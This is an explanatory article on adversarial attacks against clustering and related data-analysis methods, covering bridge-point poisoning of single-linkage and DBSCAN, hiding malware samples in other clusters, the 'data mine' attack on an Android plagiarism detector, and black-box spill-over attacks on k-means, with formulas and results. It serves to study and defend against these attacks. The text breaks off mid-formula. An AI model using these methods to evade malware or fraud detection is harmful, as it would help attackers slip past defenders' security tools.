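# Adversarial attacks on clustering, outlier detection, feature selection and metric learning

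## What does it mean to attack these methods?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learning algorithms behave when someone chooses the data to make them fail. Most of its results concern deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and chatbots. Clustering, outlier detection, feature selection and metric learning are older data analysis tools, and most versions of them don't use neural networks, so it is a separate question whether the same kinds of attack work on them. The answer matters in practice because companies run these methods on data that outsiders can send in, such as payments, emails, web traffic and files that might be viruses.

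All four kinds of method start from a table. Each row is a point, such as a customer or an email, and each column is a feature, a number that describes the point. Points with similar numbers lie close together, and most of these methods use the distances between points.

### The four tasks

Clustering splits a set of points into groups, so that points in one group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Nobody tells the algorithm what the groups should be. A shop might cluster its customers by what they buy and send each group a different catalogue. The best-known method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) treats any clustering algorithm as a function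 f that takes a dataset D and returns a clustering C = f(D). This covers methods that put each point in exactly one cluster, methods that give it a probability for each cluster, and methods that build a hierarchy of nested groups.

An outlier detector, also called an anomaly detector, computes a score for how unusual a point is and flags the point if the score passes a threshold. Card issuers use one to stop payments that look very different from a customer's earlier ones. The score can be as simple as the point's distance from the average of past data or from its tenth-nearest neighbour. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers.

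Feature selection keeps some columns of the table and discards the rest. A hospital with two hundred measurements per patient may want the ten that best predict who will need to come back, because ten are cheaper to collect and easier for a doctor to check. Some methods rank the columns one at a time by how closely they track the outcome. Others fit a model with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to exactly zero, and keep the columns whose coefficients are not zero. Either way, the output is a list of columns, and any model analysts build afterwards can use only those columns.

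Metric learning fits the distance itself to data. Straight-line distance weights every feature equally, which is rarely what anyone wants. Two photographs of the same face, for example, can differ in most of their pixels. The algorithm takes pairs that belong together and pairs that do not, and learns a distance that puts the matching pairs close together and the others far apart. A common form is d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀM(x − y)), where M is a matrix of learned weights. Setting M to the identity matrix gives straight-line distance. Photo apps that gather all the pictures of one person rely on a learned distance of some kind. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the most common label among the known points closest to it, can also use one.

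### Evasion and poisoning

The best-known attack in the field is the adversarial example, which comes from image recognition. It is a picture with a small deliberate change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a deep image classifier return the wrong class. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a network return a class of their choosing. Goodfellow and colleagues then found a method that needs only one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Here L is the network's error on the picture x, and the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value raises that error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error. Researchers still dispute why deep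 networks are vulnerable to this.

Earlier models had failed this way too. In 2004, two groups showed how to get spam past linear filters, which mostly add up weights for words. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) complain that several surveys still date the whole field from 2014.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input so that a trained, fixed model handles it wrongly. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds or changes data that the method learns from, to change its result. NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues sent fake network traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms from the traffic it collected, so that it learned the wrong patterns for worms.

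### The attacker

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, a scheme they adapted from earlier work on classifiers. The goal includes the security property that the attacker wants to break, which may be availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack makes the whole result unusable. An integrity attack moves particular points into a different group while disturbing the rest as little as possible. For example, a malware author may want a new virus to be grouped with an unrelated family of programs. Biggio and colleagues chose this definition because clustering has no equivalent of the "spam" class in a spam filter, where an integrity attack gets spam through while ordinary mail arrives as usual. A privacy attack uses the clusters to infer facts about the people whose records were clustered. The goal also includes whether the attack is targeted,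 meaning that it concerns chosen points, or indiscriminate, meaning that it may affect any point.

The scheme describes an attacker's knowledge by whether they know the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, which NIST calls a white-box setting. A black-box attack uses only the method's outputs. Many realistic attackers fall in between. They cannot see the defender's data but can build a surrogate, a stand-in dataset from the same source. For malware, that source might be a honeypot, a machine its owner leaves exposed so that malicious programs will infect it.

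Researchers make the generous assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge so that they can study the worst case. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this gives an upper bound on the damage, which can be used to judge weaker attackers. That is true only if the attacker finds the best possible attack. For clustering, finding it is so hard that they use rules of thumb instead, so an attacker with perfect knowledge could do at least as much damage as their experiments show.

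Capability is the attacker's budget. In the 2013 set-up the attacker may add up to m points and cannot touch the others, like someone who sends files to a honeypot without access to what it already holds. Every added point has to stay inside a box of permitted feature values, for instance the smallest box that contains the real data. If the attacker starts from real objects there is also a limit on how far each may move, because a virus that its author edits too heavily stops working. Put together, this makes the attack an optimisation problem:

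maximise E_θ∼μ [ g(A′; θ) ] subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A)

A is the set of points the attacker starts from (possibly empty), A′ is the set the attacker submits, and Ω(A) contains the sets the budget allows the attacker to submit. The function g measures how well the outcome serves the attacker's goal. θ represents the facts about the data and the algorithm, and μ represents the attacker's beliefs about those facts. With perfect knowledge, μ assigns all probability to the true θ, so no averaging is needed. For an availability attack, g is the distance between the clusterings with and without the attack. For an integrity attack, the attacker picks a target clustering and tries to minimize the distance between it and the clustering the attack produces.

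Statisticians had long studied whether a clustering survives small random changes to the data. Biggio and colleagues argue that those results do not show whether it would survive an attack, because an attacker's changes target the algorithm.

### Why an attack on clustering is usually poisoning

A classifier learns from one dataset and is then applied to another. Ordinary clustering only groups the data it is given, so there are no later inputs for a fixed model to misclassify. Biggio and colleagues conclude that an attacker can influence the result only through the data to be clustered, which makes every such attack a form of poisoning.

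The literature uses these terms less consistently. Biggio and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for the availability attack and call the hiding of points "obfuscation", although both attacks change the algorithm's input data. In their systematic review, *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) classify the same hiding attack as evasion. Counts of "evasion attacks on clustering" therefore need some care.

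Some clustering methods, however, do have a test phase. A run of k-means produces k centres, which can be kept as a fixed model that assigns new points to the nearest centre without clustering again. This makes evasion possible. Omari, Kim and Montague (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, studied k-means used as an image classifier. Deep clustering, in which a neural network learns the features and the groups together, also has a test phase. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, added a small pattern to a fraction of the unlabelled training images. Clean images still clustered much as usual, but new images with the pattern tended to land in the wrong groups. This kind of attack, called a backdoor, requires access to both the training data and the later inputs.

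Outlier detectors and learned distances are normally trained first and then used on new data, so both evasion and poisoning apply to them. Feature selection is closer to clustering. It runs on a single dataset and returns a list of features, so an attacker changes the list by changing the dataset.

### Measuring success without labels

An attack on a classifier can be scored by the share of inputs that now get the wrong label. Clustering has no correct labels to compare with, and even the cluster numbers are arbitrary. If an algorithm returns the same groups with "cluster 1" and "cluster 2" swapped, every point in them has a different number, but the grouping is the same. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about backdoors, where the usual measure of success, counting flipped labels, does not carry over. Researchers therefore run the algorithm with and without the attack and measure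 how much the two groupings differ. They leave out any points the attacker added, so the comparison covers only the original data.

Biggio and colleagues do this by looking at pairs. Write the clustering as a matrix Y with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product YYᵀ then has a row and a column for each point, and its entry for two points is 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they do not. The arbitrary cluster numbers have disappeared. If Y′ is the clustering after the attack, the distance is

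d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F means squaring every entry of the matrix, adding the squares up and taking the square root.

Suppose an attack turns the clusters {1,2} and {3,4} into {1,2,3} and {4}. Four points make six pairs:

| Pair | Together before | Together after | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 and 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 and 4 | no | no | no |
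| 2 and 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 and 4 | no | no | no |
| 3 and 4 | yes | no | yes |

Three pairs change. Each appears twice in the matrix (for example, at row 1, column 3 and at row 3, column 1), so six entries of the difference are 1 or −1 and the distance is √6, about 2.45. Strictly, this distance is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, though Biggio and colleagues describe it as counting them.

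The distance from the clean clustering has no fixed scale, and large clusters dominate it. Merging two clusters of 50 points each changes 2,500 pairs, for a distance of about 71. Moving one point from the first cluster to the second changes 99 pairs, for a distance of about 14. If that point is the virus the attacker wanted to hide, the second attack has succeeded completely, despite the much smaller distance. This distance suits availability attacks, but when the goal is to hide a point, one has to measure the distance to the attacker's target instead.

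The other usual measure, adjusted mutual information, does have a scale: 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Mutual information (MI) is the amount that knowing a point's cluster in one partition tells you about its cluster in the other. Two random partitions share a little of it by luck, more so when there are many small clusters, and the adjustment subtracts that luck:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H + H′) − E[MI])

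E[MI] is the average mutual information over random partitions with the same cluster sizes. H and H′ are the entropies of the two partitions, and each is the most information that partition can share with another. A successful availability attack lowers the score from 1 towards 0, and can take it slightly below 0.

For the four points above, this measure is exactly 0. Any split into three points and one keeps one of the original pairs together and separates the other, so {1,2,3},{4} has as much in common with the original as a random split of the same sizes. Merging all four points into one cluster also gives 0. The pairwise distance differs between the two results. It is √6 for the split into three and one, and √8, about 2.83, for the merger, which changes four pairs, the most that any regrouping of {1,2},{3,4} can change. Four points are too few to judge an attack by, but the example shows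 that two attacks can score the same on one measure and differently on the other.

Neither of them shows that the clean clustering was any good. Experimenters often also compare the clusters with the data's true classes, which they know and the algorithm does not. Of the ten clustering papers that Mohus and Li reviewed, about half used measures based on right and wrong assignments, and four reported the number of clusters. The number of clusters alone can mislead. In one of the 2013 experiments, on malware, each randomly placed point became its own cluster, so the count rose steadily while the grouping of the original points did not change.

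### A thin literature

NIST counted more than 11,354 references about adversarial machine learning on the preprint server arXiv from 2021 to July 2024. Mohus and Li searched 9,129 records for attacks on unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels, and found 86 papers, 47 of them unpublished. Only ten of the 86 are about clustering. Forty-two cover generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn to produce realistic fake data, and 25 cover autoencoders, networks that compress data and rebuild it.

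Mohus and Li's abstract says that most of this research focuses on privacy attacks, such as attempts to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the review's own breakdown, however, privacy papers appear to make up at most 39 of the 86 (about 33 on generative networks, five on autoencoders and one on clustering). The clustering paper proposes a protection, and Mohus and Li found no privacy attacks on clustering.

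The review's search terms included clustering, autoencoders and generative networks but not outlier detection, feature selection or metric learning. The review also left out everything from before 2011, including the 2008 work in which Dutrisac and Skillicorn first showed how to hide points at the edge of a cluster or merge two clusters by placing points between them. The last round of searching was in August 2022.

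The review does not appear to have a direct successor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) covers only deep networks. Tekeste and colleagues cite 253 works and acknowledge that image classification and language processing largely shaped their categories. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer, with 53 papers on attacks against models for tabular data. But its search required the phrase "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", so it could have missed papers on poisoning clustering algorithms, which need not use those terms. *Sonic* (2024), which presents a faster way to poison clustering, calls unsupervised learning "comparatively under-explored", and Zhou and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that clustering had received far less attention than supervised tasks.

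## Can a few added points join or shatter clusters?

The earliest attacks on clustering targeted algorithms that build groups by linking neighbouring points. Two points share a cluster if a chain of short steps connects them, however far apart they are. This helps find long or curved groups, which k-means would split, but it also means that an attacker who can add one linking point may be able to change the clusters.

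### Why one point is enough

Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, in which the height of each merge is the distance between the two clusters it combined. To get a set of clusters, an analyst cuts the tree at some height, which undoes every merge above it.

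Cutting at a height of 2 puts the points 0, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7 on a line into two clusters, because neighbours within each group are 1 apart and the groups are 3 apart (from 2 to 5). Adding a bridge point at 3.5 joins all seven points into one cluster, because the new point is only 1.5 away from both 2 and 5. In k-means with two centres, the same point would shift one centre from 1 to about 1.6, or the other from 6 to about 5.4, and no original point would change groups.

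DBSCAN, the best-known density-based algorithm, takes a distance ε and a number minPts. A core point has at least minPts points within ε of it, counting itself. Core points within ε of each other go into the same cluster. A non-core point within ε of a core point joins that point's cluster, and DBSCAN labels everything else as noise. *Faster DBSCAN via subsampled similarity queries*, by Jiang, Jang and Łacki, describes the clusters as the connected components of a graph, so one extra connection can merge two clusters. With ε = 2 and minPts = 3, the point at 3.5 is a core point because 2, 5 and the point itself are within ε, and it connects the groups as it did in single-linkage. HDBSCAN*, a later version of DBSCAN, builds a hierarchy and picks a suitable ε for each part of the data. With minPts set to 1, it behaves much like single-linkage.

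At a fixed cut, added points can join single-linkage clusters but can't shatter them, because they add links and remove none. Clusters can shatter when the analyst lowers the cut to undo a merger. With a single bridge at 3.5, lowering the cut to 1.2 restores both groups and leaves the bridge on its own. But if the attacker adds points at 3 and 4 instead, the data become eight points spaced 1 apart. A cut above 1 then gives one cluster and a cut below 1 gives eight, so no cut recovers the original two.

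The shattered result is closer to the original than the joined one by the pairwise distance that Biggio and colleagues use. Joining two clusters of n points each changes n² pairs, while breaking both into single points changes n(n − 1), which is slightly fewer. An analyst who wanted to stay as close as possible to the original grouping would therefore end up with fragments, which helps explain the experiments.

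### Choosing where to put the bridges

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked single-linkage clustering because security tools used it widely. Their attacker has perfect knowledge and adds points one at a time, each where it seems to do the most damage. No formula predicts how the clustering will change, so finding the exact best position would mean trying a huge number of positions and rerunning the algorithm for each. When they mapped the damage for a small two-dimensional dataset, it peaked between clusters that lay close together.

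They therefore considered only k − 1 positions, where k is the number of clusters. Cutting the dendrogram into k clusters undoes the last k − 1 merges. Each of these merges links the nearest members of two groups, and the attacker's candidate is a point between those two members. The attacker can read all the candidates off the dendrogram. In the example above, k is 2, so the only candidate is the point at 3.5.

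The attack has three variants, which differ in how they pick among the candidates. "Best" adds each candidate in turn, runs the clustering again and keeps the one that did the most damage. "Hard" saves that time by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters beside it, and calculates the damage on that assumption. This favours bridges between large clusters. "Soft" makes the same assumption but replaces yes-or-no membership with the probability that a point x belongs to a cluster c:

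p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the share of all points in cluster c. The likelihood p(x | c) is the average of exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h) over the cluster's members xⱼ, so it is high when many of them are near x, and h sets how quickly a member's contribution falls with distance. The smoother score matters when a gap is too wide for one point to bridge. The first point placed in such a gap merges no clusters, so Best does not choose it. Soft can start a bridge between two large, distant clusters and complete it with later points.

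In the experiments, the algorithm chose the cut again after every added point, taking the one whose clusters were closest to the clean clustering. This gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because a real analyst would not know the clean clustering. The results therefore show the least damage that these particular points could do.

Biggio and colleagues report two measures. Split is the largest number of final clusters that any one original cluster is spread across. Merge is the largest number of original clusters with members in any one final cluster. Both are 1 if nothing has changed. The table gives split / merge, averaged over five runs with the attacker's full budget. "Random" places each point at random in the smallest box around the data, and "Random (Best)" tries k − 1 random points and keeps the most damaging.

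| Attack | Artificial data, 20% | Malware, 5% | Digits, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |

The artificial data were 80 points in two banana-shaped bands, which the algorithm initially divided into four clusters. The attacker added 20 points, a fifth of the new total, and the number of clusters rose to between 7 and 14, depending on the variant. Even random points did some harm, since in two dimensions a random point has a fair chance of landing in a gap.

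The malware test used a simplified version of an existing system that groups malicious programs by their web traffic, with features such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses they contact. In each run, 475 programs formed about nine clusters before the attacker added up to 25 points. Soft did best, and its lead grew as more points were added, because some clusters were too far apart for a single point to bridge. With all 25 points added, there were about 20 to 25 clusters.

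The attack needed far fewer points on images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues took 330 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6 from MNIST and treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature. The attack began to damage the clustering when the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images. The first bridge images looked like the digits on either side of the gap, for example a 0 and a 6. Random points had no effect because, in so many dimensions, they land far from all other points and form their own clusters.

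The experiment allowed at most 100 clusters, and the count went straight to that limit. The figure of 34 pieces is roughly a third of that maximum and might have been higher with a higher limit. The split score also doesn't account for the size of the pieces, so a cluster that loses 33 single images scores the same as one that breaks into 34 equal parts. The attack produced far too many clusters but hardly mixed the digits, since a merge score of 1.02 means that nearly every final cluster contained only one digit.

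### Hiding points in someone else's cluster

A criminal may want only to avoid standing out in a clustering, not to disrupt it. In *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) argued that the records of people with something to hide tend to be unusual, because their activity is illicit, but not very unusual, because they try to look normal. Such records would form small clusters at the fringes of normal ones, where many mainstream algorithms cannot detect them.

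Biggio and colleagues tested their own hiding attack, obfuscation, on the same digits. They added 100 images of the digit 3, which at first formed a cluster of their own. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the 6s and everything else to stay as it was. For each 3, called a, the attack finds the closest 6, called d, and moves a towards it in a straight line:

a′ = a + α(d − a), where α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖)

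The budget d_max is the furthest any image may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so switching 16 pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 4, as does changing all 784 by about 0.14. As before, the algorithm chose the cut closest to the original four clusters, which favoured the defender.

With small budgets, the cluster of 3s broke into two or three pieces. With d_max between about 3 and 4, the attack worked almost perfectly. The algorithm returned three clusters, one of which held both the 3s and the 6s, and the altered images still looked like 3s. Above 4, the attack began to fail, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again.

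The larger budget weakened the attack because it removed the bridges between the two groups. At moderate budgets, some of the altered 3s lay between the groups and connected the remaining 3s to the 6s. With a larger budget, those images moved closer to the 6s, leaving a gap between them and the remaining 3s where the algorithm could cut. Moving every image as far as allowed was therefore a poor use of the budget. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could alter just enough images to form a bridge and leave the rest of the 3s untouched, but they did not test this.

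### Does complete-linkage help?

One fix is complete-linkage clustering, which merges clusters in the same way but measures the distance between their farthest members instead of their closest. With the six points above and a cut at 2, no cluster can contain two points more than 2 apart, so no number of bridge points can put 0 and 7 in the same cluster.

An added point can still do harm. If the new point is again at 3.5 and the algorithm has already paired 0 with 1 and 5 with 6, the point 2 is 1.5 from the new point but 2 from the far end of {0, 1}. It therefore merges with the new point, and the original group {0, 1, 2} loses a member. Each merge depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes an early merge can change later ones too.

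In *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*, Biggio, Bulò and colleagues (2014) followed up the 2013 work with an attack designed specifically for the complete-linkage algorithm. They report that it worked on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters malware by its behaviour, and found that adding a very small percentage of samples could significantly compromise it. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017) proposed a detection method for systems of this kind.

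### Merging copied apps with genuine ones

In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States targeted AnDarwin, a tool Crussell had helped build to find plagiarised Android apps. It had processed 265,000 apps from 17 markets. AnDarwin uses DBSCAN to cluster near-identical apps, and if a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one is probably a copy. Its designers had made it robust to attempts to disguise an individual app, but not to attacks on the clustering.

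Crussell and Kegelmeyer call their attack a "confidence attack". The attacker merges clusters of unrelated apps so that the tool flags innocent developers. The tool's operators then waste time on false alarms or stop using it.

AnDarwin represents an app as a set of features from its code, and measures the similarity of two apps as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. It links two apps if their similarity is at least a threshold T. To merge two clusters, the attacker picks an app in each and submits a chain of invented apps between them, called data mines, each just similar enough to the next to be linked.

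The number of mines follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the two apps have n features each and none in common. Each step along the series drops nx of the first app's features, where x is a fraction, and adds nx of the second's. Two successive apps then share n(1 − x) features out of n(1 + x), so their similarity is (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). Getting from one app to the other takes 1/x steps, and there is one mine fewer than there are steps:

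mines = (1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

With a threshold of 0.5 that is two mines, and with 0.8 it is eight. Apps that already share features need fewer, so the formula gives an upper bound. It does not depend on the number of features, so large apps are no harder to bridge than small ones. If one app is much larger than the other, the attacker first needs extra mines to build up the smaller one, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio.

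This works for minPts of 2 or 3, because each mine has itself and its two neighbours within reach. For higher values, the mines must be closer together, so Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, replace T in the formula with T^(2/(minPts − 1)). With T = 0.8 and minPts = 5, the number of mines rises from 8 to about 17, plus up to ten more to ensure that both end points are core points. A defender can therefore force the attacker to use more mines by raising T or minPts, but the tool will then miss some plagiarised apps.

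They tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps and compared several merging orders, such as largest first or most similar first. A few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. No bridge accidentally pulled in a third cluster, which they attributed to the sparse feature space. In denser data, such accidents might make the attack easier.

The adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points that two clusterings treat alike and corrects for chance, fell much faster than adjusted mutual information under the same attack. Studies that report only adjusted mutual information may therefore understate the damage from this kind of attack.

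Crussell and Kegelmeyer also proposed a defence. The defender simulates an attack on some data, computes several outlier measures for each point, and trains a classifier to recognise the mines. The classifier then removes suspicious points from the real data before clustering. Training on as few as five simulated merges restored accuracy almost completely, and the method worked as long as the defender assumed less tampering than there was. When the attacker merged the clusters with the most original apps first, accuracy fell faster, and the defence became less stable when there were many merges.

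In these tests, however, the simulated attack merged clusters in the same order as the real one. A defender is unlikely to know that order. Crussell and Kegelmeyer say it would be more realistic to train on one order and test on another, but they leave that for future work.

### Attacking without clustering again

These early attacks exploited the structure of one algorithm. A more general approach is to try many changes, check how each affects the clusters and keep the best, but this requires rerunning the clustering each time. For density-based methods, the computation for a single run can grow with the square of the number of points. *Sonic* (2024; journal version January 2026) addresses this problem. It builds on a slower genetic attack, which improves a population of candidate changes by selecting, mixing and mutating them.

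The attacker in *Sonic* alters existing points instead of adding new ones. If D is the clean data, D′ the altered data and C the clustering algorithm, the attack looks for changes that minimise

AMI(C(D), C(D′)) + λ · (number of altered feature values)

subject to no value changing by more than δ. AMI is adjusted mutual information, here with the larger of the two entropies in the denominator instead of their average. The second term discourages the attack from touching more features than it needs to. DBSCAN and its relatives can also label points as noise, and if all the noise counted as one group, a cluster that had dissolved into noise would look intact. *Sonic* avoids this by giving each noise point its own label.

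Most of the data never change, so *Sonic* saves time by clustering the untouched points once and storing the result. It uses FISHDBC, an approximate version of HDBSCAN* that can add new points without starting again. For each candidate attack, it copies the stored state, inserts only the altered points and gets the new clusters. Mutations usually move an altered point towards the nearest point of the cluster the attacker wants to merge with, so the search tends to build bridges between clusters. The attack stops improving after about 110 rounds.

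On 4,000 MNIST images with 1% of them altered, *Sonic* was on average 27 times faster than the same kind of attack run directly on HDBSCAN*. With 10% altered, it was 8 to 10 times faster because it had to insert more points each time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 84 times faster with 1% altered and 22 times faster with 10%. It offers no speed advantage on datasets with fewer than about 200 features or 500 points. Across a wide range of budgets, it did very similar damage to the direct attack.

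*Sonic* also tested transfer, by clustering the altered data with algorithms other than the surrogate. The data were MNIST images of 0s and 4s, and about 2,300 posts on four topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. The attacks in the table used the surrogate set up to imitate HDBSCAN*. A score of 1 means that the clusters did not change. The small budget was δ = 0.2 with 1% of the images or 5% of the posts altered, and the large budget was δ = 0.5 with 10% altered. Average linkage uses the average distance between members of two clusters, and Ward's method merges the pair that least increases the spread within clusters.

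| Algorithm attacked | MNIST, small | MNIST, large | Posts, small | Posts, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single-linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete-linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

DBSCAN* is a version of DBSCAN that treats points at the edge of a cluster as noise. About 40 altered images were enough to nearly destroy the clusters of all three algorithms that rely on chains of neighbours, while the other three barely changed. This fits the bridge explanation. However, *Sonic* reports how well HDBSCAN* clustered the clean data (0.96 against the true digits), but not how well the linkage methods did. If single-linkage had already done badly on the clean data, its low scores after the attack would mean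 less.

The choice of surrogate also mattered. On the posts, HDBSCAN* scored 0.96 under either budget when the attack was built on an imitation of DBSCAN* or single-linkage, but 0.68 and 0.49 under the two budgets when it was built on an imitation of HDBSCAN* itself.

The high scores in the lower half of the table don't show that those algorithms are safe either. *Sonic* also reports how the scores differ when the attack targets each algorithm directly. For Ward's method on the posts, the direct attack lowered the score to about 0.72 with the small budget and 0.58 with the large one, compared with 0.96 and 0.93 for the transferred attack. Much of the apparent robustness of Ward's method therefore came from testing it with points designed for a different algorithm.

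The text results are also limited because *Sonic* directly changed each post's features, which were 150 numbers that a language model and a compression step computed from the text. A real attacker would have to write a post that produced the changed numbers. Biggio and colleagues had raised this difficulty in 2013, but it was minor for their malware features and digit images, because a change in a feature corresponded directly to a change in the program's traffic or in a pixel.

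## Can k-means, spectral and deep clustering be attacked as black boxes?

Bridge attacks hardly affect k-means and Ward's method, which look for compact groups instead of following chains of neighbours. Around 2020, two research groups tried a more general approach that treats the algorithm as a black box. The attacker changes some of the data and uses the resulting clusters to choose the next change.

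These attackers don't know which algorithm is running or what its settings are, but they hold the whole dataset and can have it clustered as often as they like.

### How moving one point can move another

K-means tries to minimise a cost, which is the sum of the squared distances between each point and the centre of its cluster. Suppose there are two points at 0, two at 5.5 and ten at 10, and k is 2. Whatever lies at 5.5 can go with the zeros or with the tens, at these costs:

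| Data | 5.5s with the zeros | 5.5s with the tens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.25 | 33.75 |
| One 5.5 moved to 10 | 20.17 | 18.56 |

In the original data, the split with the lower squared error puts both 5.5s with the zeros. If the attacker moves one 5.5 to 10, the other now belongs with the tens, although its own value has not changed. This is a spill-over. Together, the two 5.5s kept the centre of the zeros' cluster at 2.75. With one gone, the centre drops to 1.83, and keeping the other in that cluster adds more to the error.

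K-means does not always find the split with the lowest sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. If it started from the old clusters, it would leave the second 5.5 where it was, because that point is 3.67 from its own centre and 4.5 from the tens. Software therefore usually runs the algorithm from several starting positions and keeps the result with the lowest sum. Ward's method makes the same switch, because its last merge is whichever adds least to that sum.

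A much smaller move is enough. If the attacker gradually raises one of the 5.5s, the clusters stay the same until it reaches about 5.77, when both points join the cluster of tens. This all-or-nothing response rules out the usual attack on a neural network, which follows the gradient of its error. Most small changes leave every point in its cluster, so the gradient is zero, and at the jumps it is undefined.

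Spectral clustering adds a step before k-means. As *Mitigating the Impact of Noisy Edges on Graph-Based Algorithms* (2024) describes it, the algorithm builds a graph of the data, uses the graph to give each point new coordinates, and runs k-means on those. The coordinates come from the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W. W holds the weight w_ij of the link between each pair of points, and D holds each point's total weight on its diagonal. If f assigns a number to every point, then

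fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

This is small when strongly linked points get similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues have that property, so they make good coordinates. Like single-linkage, spectral clustering can find long or curved groups. Normalised versions also adjust for each point's total weight.

### Changing a single point

*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) introduced the term "spill-over" and an attack that changes only one point. The attack works on two clusters at a time. The attacker picks the point in the first cluster closest to the centre of the second, since it probably lies near the boundary. The attacker then looks for the change to that point that most alters the clustering, as measured by the pairwise distance that Biggio and colleagues proposed, while keeping the change to each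 feature j within a limit Δ_j.

Without a gradient, the attacker has to search by trial and error. The method first tries a range of changes to the data, clustering after each one. It then fits a smooth surface through the results, uses the surface to choose the next change, and updates the surface with the new result. Chhabra and colleagues found that this worked much better than two common random search methods, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing.

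A defender might throw out a point that looks odd, so the limits have to keep the altered point ordinary. Chhabra and colleagues start from the Mahalanobis depth,

D(x) = 1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x̄ is the mean of the data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. The depth is 1 at the mean and falls towards 0 as a point gets further away, relative to the spread of the data. Two clusters can have their joint mean in the empty space between them, so the attack computes the depth for each cluster separately and adds the results. With many features Σ often has no inverse. In that case the attack does the calculation one feature at a time and takes the lowest score. It chooses the limits so that the altered point scores higher than at least a tenth of the real data.

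This is a weak test of whether a point looks normal, because it checks one feature at a time. It would miss that a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 50 kg is unusual, since neither value is unusual on its own. With hundreds of pixels, almost every genuine image also has an unusual value somewhere, which makes the test easier to pass. In one MNIST experiment the altered image scored only 0.067, but about half of the real images scored lower.

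### What the theorem proves

Chhabra and colleagues also prove that spill-over can happen in k-means when a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separates the two clusters. Call the centres c₁ and c₂. The attacker takes a point x from the side of the first cluster that faces the second and moves it exactly onto c₂. The second centre stays where it is. The first centre shifts away from x's old position by ‖x − c₁‖/(n₁ − 1), where n₁ is the number of points the cluster had. Call the new centre c₁′. Another member y of the first cluster, on the same side as x, is now closer to c₂ than to its own centre if

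‖y − c₂‖² − ‖y − c₁‖² < ‖c₁ − c₁′‖² + 2⟨y − c₁, c₁ − c₁′⟩

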